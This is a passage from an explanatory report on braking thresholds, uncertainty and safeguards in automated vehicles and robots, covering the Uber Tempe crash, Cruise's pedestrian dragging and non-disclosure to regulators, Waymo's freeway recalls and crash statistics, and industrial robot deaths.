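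To predict an object's path, the software combined its past positions with a "goal" that depended on its label. The software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and predicted that the object would stay where it was. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software stopped using an object's past positions whenever its label changed.

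Suppose a person is 12 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 8 feet from it. At that pace she will reach the lane in two more seconds. Software that keeps only her latest position cannot predict this because it cannot calculate her speed. In Tempe, the software kept changing its label for the woman and discarded her earlier positions each time, so until the last moments it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

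The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from the movement of someone it had consistently labelled that way. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers often encountered them and practised for this with motorised dummies.

### Why the car did not brake hard

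Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. Action suppression gave the software one second to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator the same second to take over. The system did not alert the operator when action suppression began.

After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

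Besides the delay, the limit on how quickly braking could build up was a problem. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when suppression began and covered about 60 of those feet during the one-second wait. Even without the wait, braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation suggests that it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, or at a little over 20 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later.

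The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It would have avoided the collision in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

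The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking (43 mph). But when the British centre Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed track, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably. Volvo's simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency, so Uber's car did worse largely because its designers had limited how it could respond.

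### What the threshold should be

By the cost formula from the start of this report, a car should brake when the probability p of hitting someone exceeds C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss). If a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as costly as a needless stop:

p > 1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

The car should drive on only if it is at least 99.9% likely that the road is clear. Other cost ratios give other thresholds:

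| Cost of a missed pedestrian, in needless stops | Brake if the probability of a collision exceeds | Drive on only if the probability of a clear road is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The last two columns describe the same rule, so advice to give heavy machinery a "high threshold" is ambiguous unless the action is specified. Uber in effect set a high threshold for braking, which let the car continue on weak evidence that the road was clear.

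Waiting for stronger evidence also takes time, as it did with the hospital deterioration alerts. A car has only seconds to react, and each second it waits to confirm a hazard leaves less room to stop.

### The cost of braking for nothing

A car with a threshold of 0.1% would brake in some situations where the road is clear 999 times out of 1,000. Drivers call this phantom braking, and it can be dangerous if another car is close behind. If a hard stop on a busy motorway does ten times as much harm as assumed, the harm ratio falls from 1,000 to 100 and the threshold rises to 1%.

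Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Frequent braking without a visible reason could explain this, but the NTSB gives no causes, and human drivers also get hit from behind.

Phantom braking also affects cars on sale to the public. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. That month it also opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, six of which alleged collisions with minor injuries. The number of complaints doesn't measure how often phantom braking happens, because many drivers never report it and others may mistake correct braking for a fault.

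The benefits of automatic braking are better documented. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, estimates that it reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25–27%. These figures appear in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule that requires such systems on new cars and light trucks. But the estimates are for systems with thresholds that carmakers chose, so they do not show whether braking on weaker evidence would save more people.

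The rule requires much more than most existing systems were built to do. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year.

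The rule includes two false-activation tests to discourage phantom braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. Automatic braking must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration in either test. The tests are sensible because metal under or beside a car can confuse radar, but a car could pass both and still brake unnecessarily for something that neither test includes.

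The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes a proposed rule, although its headline presents the extension as settled. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called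 the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

New cars would still have automatic braking despite a delay. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced in December that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US. However, the pledge covers only low-speed braking, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph, which is outside that range.

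### Probabilities for unfamiliar objects

A threshold of 0.1% is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the software estimates a 0.01% risk of collision whenever it detects someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and the real risk is 2%. The car keeps driving, although the real risk is 20 times the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.05% would not help, and lowering it far enough to make the car brake in this case would also make it stop for many harmless objects.

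Such small probabilities are also hard to check. If developers collect 10,000 situations in which the software put the risk at 0.1%, they should find about 10 real hazards if the estimate is right. Chance could easily produce anywhere from 5 to 15, so the test would miss a moderate error. The estimates can also look right on average but be far too low for one rare group, such as people with bicycles. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but repeating a route mostly provides more examples of ordinary traffic.

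The records from Tempe do not include a probability of collision, so nobody can say how badly calibrated the software was. They do show how the software treated objects it could not identify. It labelled them "other" and assumed that they would not move. It did not treat them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Uber's design therefore treated an unidentified object outside the car's path as if it were known to be harmless.

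Newer cars still have problems in unfamiliar or difficult conditions. NHTSA was more optimistic in 2024, when it pointed out that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided both cars and pedestrian dummies in its tests. In its 2026 proposal, however, the agency reported that 2025 models were inconsistent in preliminary tests at avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Performance in low light matters because 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

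### Slowing down or handing over when unsure

Software that is unsure does not have to choose between braking hard and driving on. It can abstain, which for a car means slowing down, stopping safely or handing control to a person. Suppose that slowing gently costs a tenth as much as a needless hard stop when the road is clear, and that it cuts the expected harm to a pedestrian by 80%. In units of one needless stop, the expected costs are:

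Driving on = 1,000p

Slowing gently = 0.1(1 − p) + 200p

Braking hard = 1 − p

Driving on is best when the risk is below about 0.01%, slowing gently is best between that and about 0.45%, and braking hard is best above that. Slowing gently lets the car respond early to weak evidence without making emergency stops for harmless objects such as plastic bags. In Tempe, the car would have started slowing about five seconds before the impact, when its sensors first detected an object it could not consistently identify.

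Abstention has the same weakness as any other threshold, because it depends on the software's own estimate of the risk. If the software confidently mislabels an unfamiliar object, that estimate may be too low to trigger even gentle slowing. In Tempe, the label changes were themselves a warning sign, but Uber's software did not treat them as one.

Checks for faulty equipment do little to catch errors in how software interprets sensor data. NHTSA's 2026 proposal includes procedures to verify that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver, which should help with a blocked camera or a broken radar. But Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, because the sensors were working and the software misinterpreted their data.

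NHTSA's brief summary of its tests of 2025 models mentions only how consistently the cars avoided contact. Impact speeds would be more useful for judging abstention, because a car that slows down before a collision in the dark is safer than one that collides at full speed.

Handing control to a person works only if they have enough time to react. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. In the emergency, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 12 feet in that time.

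Late handovers also occur in privately owned cars. In June 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using the driver-assistance system Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact. A driver who relies on the alert has almost no chance of reacting in time, though one who is already watching the road may have begun to react by then.

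### The person behind the wheel

Uber relied on its operator to deal with emergencies that its software was not allowed to handle. A reliable supervisor would justify a higher braking threshold. If the supervisor prevents a share q of the collisions that the software leaves to them, the expected cost of not braking falls to (1 − q) × p × C_miss, and with a cost ratio of 1,000 the car should brake when:

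p > 1 / (1 + 1,000 × (1 − q))

The threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1% if the supervisor prevents 90% of collisions, and to about 9% if the supervisor prevents 99%. But if the developer assumes 99% and the supervisor is looking at a phone, the threshold is about 90 times too high.

The Tempe operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity at the time.

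Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view of the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

A more conscientious operator would not necessarily have solved the problem. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Studies have found this in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The investigators wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures. Improving the software can therefore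 make the supervisor less reliable, because fewer failures occur to keep them alert.

Uber had also made the task harder. About five months before the crash, it replaced its two-person crews with a single operator, who had to watch the road and record unusual events on the tablet. The change let the company put more test cars on the road. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others, but still did not introduce regular checks.

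Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that the important failure was in these safety measures, since everyone expected experimental software to make mistakes. The investigators ranked the operator's inattention first and listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the source of several contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe mistakenly write that the investigators declared this culture the official cause. The investigators also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

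Raji and Dobbe are still right that the technical and human failures are hard to separate. Action suppression and the operator's inattention each made the other more dangerous. Uber weakened both safeguards, automatic braking and the operator's attention, and let each depend on the other.

They find a similar pattern in a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. The car did not detect the danger, sound a warning or brake, and the driver did not intervene. The investigators again blamed over-reliance on automation, partly because Autopilot monitored the driver's attention through steering wheel movements, which can show that a hand is on the wheel but not that the driver is watching the road.

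### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. It had first shortened and then removed the action suppression delay, and it let the car brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

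Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes if both tried to use them. Uber went back to two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

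Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. This version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross. It began braking with more than 4 seconds left, early enough to prevent the collision. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults that caused this crash, but engineers who know what went wrong can fix one case without making the software better at handling other unfamiliar situations.

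The company had added the delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it also told NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more of this braking. This is encouraging, but the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a single short loop. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. It can wait longer before braking and still stop in time, so the result does not show how many false alarms the same software would have produced at the speed of the Tempe crash.

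## Driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo

Unlike Uber's test car, a driverless taxi has no operator who can brake, so its software must also control what the car does after something goes wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

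Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs a much larger fleet. It reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and California banned them from its freeways.

### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Exponent's analysis is attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The woman had crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the lane next to the taxi's.

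| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | A Nissan in the next lane hits the woman without braking | 17.6 |
| 1.2 before | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 |
| 0.25 before | Taxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | Taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.8 after | Taxi stops for less than a tenth of a second, then pulls forward | 0 |
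| 5.8 after | Software detects that one wheel is turning differently and orders a stop | – |
| 8.8 after | Taxi stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths showed they might collide. But it did not account for how a collision could affect the taxi's lane.

Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), however, argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid the first impact. Exponent's figures lend this some support. A brake command 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her would have been early enough to avoid the collision, so the software had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her to issue one. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision might have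 been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

It is clearer why the car dragged the woman. Cruise's software used the last tracked position of an object to work out which side of the car it had hit. The woman was lying so low that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

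The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it kept looking for a place to stop and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not track them. The taxi finally stopped because its software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault in the car.

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because its software was wrong about where she was. How the software classified her made no difference, since after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person. In the Uber crash, by contrast, the software had kept changing how it classified the pedestrian.

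### When the safe response does harm

Pulling over was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe state that a driverless car is meant to reach when something is wrong. This usually means standing still, preferably out of traffic. Cruise's software responded according to the problem. A taxi with a minor fault could finish its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had lost all ability to drive itself stopped quickly in its lane.

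Pulling over is often sensible, because other drivers may crash into a car that stops in a busy lane. But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that in this case, a manoeuvre meant to make people safer caused the dragging. The comparison used for braking applies here too. If r is the probability that someone is under the car or touching it, the car should move only if r × C_drag, the expected harm from moving, is less than C_block, the harm from blocking the lane. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, r has to be below 0.1%. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her has no basis for putting r that low. Cruise's rule assigned a response to each category of collision without estimating r, so one wrong classification was enough to cause a second injury.

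A rule that the car must always stay where it is would fail on a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane, for example. A better rule would make the response depend on what information the software lacks. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a remote worker to confirm that it can move. Cruise's taxi waited about 0.05 seconds, which is far too short for anyone to intervene.

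### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, left its meeting unaware of the dragging.

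The video played without trouble in a meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The video could have informed the regulators, but only if it played properly and they noticed the few seconds that showed this.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision, and did not correct their own account when they learned more.

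Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

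The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless trips in every city. It recalled 950 driving systems to change how they respond to collisions. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

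### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Five months later its cars began entering construction zones, in incidents Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

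Waymo gave two reasons. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so once again a response meant to be safe put the car in danger.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents and decided on a recall on 8 June. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update sent to cars the company owns. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo returned to the freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

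The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get around police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country.

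On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which covered the closed lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for that problem, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

The second recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

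### Why the recall counts differ

News reports give two sizes for the recalls, 3,871 and 4,488 vehicles. The figures refer to different recalls:

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Driving systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| Closed lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |

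The June recall left out Waymo's new sixth-generation vans, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The November recalls appear to cover the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that also gave 3,871 as the number of vehicles in the November recalls, a figure probably carried over from June.

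The size of the fleet also changed between the filings, so the difference of 617 vehicles is not the number of new vans. In May, a recall over flooded roads had covered only 3,791 vehicles, even though it included both generations.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

In its own analysis, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

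The hard part of such a comparison is estimating the human crash rate. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* describes the method used by Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who work at Waymo. They take police-recorded crashes from the counties where Waymo operates, keep those on roads similar to the ones its taxis use, and divide the number of cars involved by the miles that people drove on those roads. They count cars instead of crashes because Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, whoever caused it. Waymo later began to weight the human figures towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

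Police never hear about some crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. NHTSA researchers have estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the benchmark divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human crash rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would be 0.18 / 0.68 = 26% of the human rate, a reduction of about 74% instead of 82%.

Even a poor estimate of under-reporting therefore could not explain the whole difference, because the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles (a round figure), they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and Waymo would have about 194. Allowing for random variation in the 194, the reduction would still be roughly 80% to 85%.

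A more serious objection is that human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) addresses part of this objection using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Insurance claims do not depend on police reports, so their agreement with Waymo's own figures is reassuring. But the injury result rests on only two claims against Waymo, and Waymo's staff wrote the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

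There is less independent evidence. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) at the University of Central Florida compared records of crashes involving automated and human-driven cars in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. Automated cars did better in most situations, but had about five times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning, compared with human-driven cars. The data came from several companies and included cars with a person supervising, so the results may not apply to Waymo today. The study also couldn't calculate crash rates because it lacked the number of miles driven.

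Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a low average is not enough if cars drive negligently or shift risk onto particular groups of people. Construction workers in the closed lanes, for example, meet few of the taxis, so a danger to them could be large and barely affect an average over 270 million miles. Most of the record probably comes from city streets, since freeway rides for the public began only in late 2025.

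### Too few miles to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 270 million miles say little about them. By NHTSA's estimate, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. The figure includes passengers, pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. At that rate:

Expected deaths = 270 million × 1.2 / 100 million = 3.24

The actual number would vary by chance. If deaths occur independently, the probability of exactly k deaths when the expected number is m follows the Poisson formula:

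P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 3.24, the probability of no deaths is e^(−3.24), or 3.9%. The probability of two or fewer is 37%, and the probability of six or more is 11%. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers could therefore easily look much safer or much more dangerous. The next table shows which true death rates are consistent with various results.

| Deaths in 270 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% confidence interval |
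|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

Every interval includes 1.2. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research institute RAND, foresaw this problem in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their test is slightly easier to pass than one based on the table's two-sided intervals, because it checks only whether the rate is lower.

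In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of cars that included an empty, stationary Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison can no longer count zero deaths for Waymo. If Waymo's true death rate is half that of human drivers, it would take about 1.3 billion miles to show this, with eight deaths over that distance compared with 16 expected for human drivers.

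The national rate is also a crude benchmark. It covers lorries, motorcycles and rural roads, where crashes are often deadlier than in cities. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so a company would look worse by comparison if each death were counted against every car in the crash.

Cruise's history shows that a clean record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. The dragging was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If no injuries occur in n miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile (the upper limit with 95% confidence), so five million miles without an injury would have been consistent with one every 1.7 million miles.

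### Limits, remote staff, recalls and permits

Companies can reduce risk quickly by limiting where and when their cars drive. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, and in California the DMV must approve them. When Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, while the permanent fix was still in development.

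A limit on where a car may drive works only if the car can detect when it has reached that limit. Waymo could have added the planned roadworks in Phoenix to its maps, but a crew can close a lane at short notice on a freeway where the car is otherwise allowed to drive. The software then has to recognise the closure, which it failed to do. A ban on all freeways avoids this problem but means longer journeys on streets with more pedestrians.

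Remote assistance lets a person look through the car's cameras and advise it. Waymo expanded this for construction zones in its June remedy, but the incidents continued in October. At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet a second, so a worker who needs ten seconds to understand the scene is too late unless the car has already slowed down. Advice is more useful once a car has stopped, if the car waits for it. Remote workers also need a way to pass on what they see. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* notes that Cruise's remote workers seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while its crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

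Software recalls reach a whole fleet within weeks, much faster than repairs to privately owned cars, but the update may not fix the problem. Waymo reported 13 incidents before the June update and 11 in less than six weeks in the autumn. The update was therefore not enough, and because freeway mileage may have grown in between, these figures do not show whether it helped at all.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By then all the cars had new software meant to fix the fault. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after the update. A company should therefore have to show that a fault has stopped before regulators treat the recall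 as finished.

Suspending a permit is the most reliable way to stop a known danger because it does not depend on the faulty software. But regulators must first know about the danger. California's DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise in 2023, partly because the company had not told it about the dragging. The 2026 freeway ban came two days after the last construction-zone incidents, before anyone was hurt. Such near misses are much more common than deaths, so regulators can respond to them without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of data.

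A suspension can also lead to deaths if people who would have taken a driverless taxi ride with a more dangerous human driver instead. Given Waymo's 82% figure, this is a strong argument against banning its taxis from city streets, but a much weaker one for letting them back onto freeways, where they have driven less and the known fault has no final remedy.

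## Factory robots and driverless mine trucks

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets crushed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working properly. Its arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

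Employers can decide who may come near a factory robot or a mine truck, while a driverless taxi company cannot keep people off a public street. Factories and mines can therefore use safeguards that still work when the machine's software is wrong.

### What the Korean robot detected

Police first believed that the robot's sensor had mistaken the man for a box, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. A day later, an anonymous police official gave a different account in The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). The sensor was designed to identify boxes, and security video showed the man holding a box near the robot, so the box had probably triggered the robot.

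Both accounts are press reports from the first two days, when police were still checking the machine for defects. Both describe the sensor as detecting boxes, but what triggered the robot was only the police's best guess.

If the second account is right, the robot correctly detected a box and acted as programmed, so a higher decision threshold would not have helped. The danger was that the robot could move while a person was within its reach.

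CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that the head of investigations at the local police station said the machine "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot". As police described it, the robot followed a fixed program, so the death is not evidence of how often learned models mistake people for objects. But a learned model controlling the same arms could also have killed the worker.

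### A driverless truck and a water cart

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a collision at an open-pit mine. During a night shift, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. The junction was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told other drivers about it.

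The driver of an oncoming water cart had a system for monitoring the truck's path but did not realise in time that the truck would turn. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart too late to avoid it. The driver tried to get out of the way but suffered minor injuries.

WorkSafe WA does not say whether any of the truck's software used machine learning. The truck was following a route people had assigned, and the regulator blamed the unmarked junction, poor procedures for changing roads, and the truck's speed and response time. The collision is therefore evidence about how people and automated vehicles share a road, but it provides little evidence about learned models.

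### Fences, interlocks and emergency stops

The simplest safeguard is a fence around the robot. An interlock stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A worker has to press a separate reset button. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, part of the international robot standard ISO 10218, covers fences, interlocks and emergency stops.

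An emergency stop gives less protection because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the country's first such death, in 1979. The robot kept running after its arm struck a worker, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

Fences also give little protection to people whose jobs take them inside. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths over the 26 years, at least 24 of them during maintenance. Workers were often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. According to Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a temporary worker in Japan leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment and died seven months later, in January 2026.

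Lockout protects workers during maintenance. The worker switches off the power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so nobody else can turn it on. The Asia Business Daily describes a death that lockout could have prevented, in which a colleague accidentally started a robot while a woman was cleaning it.

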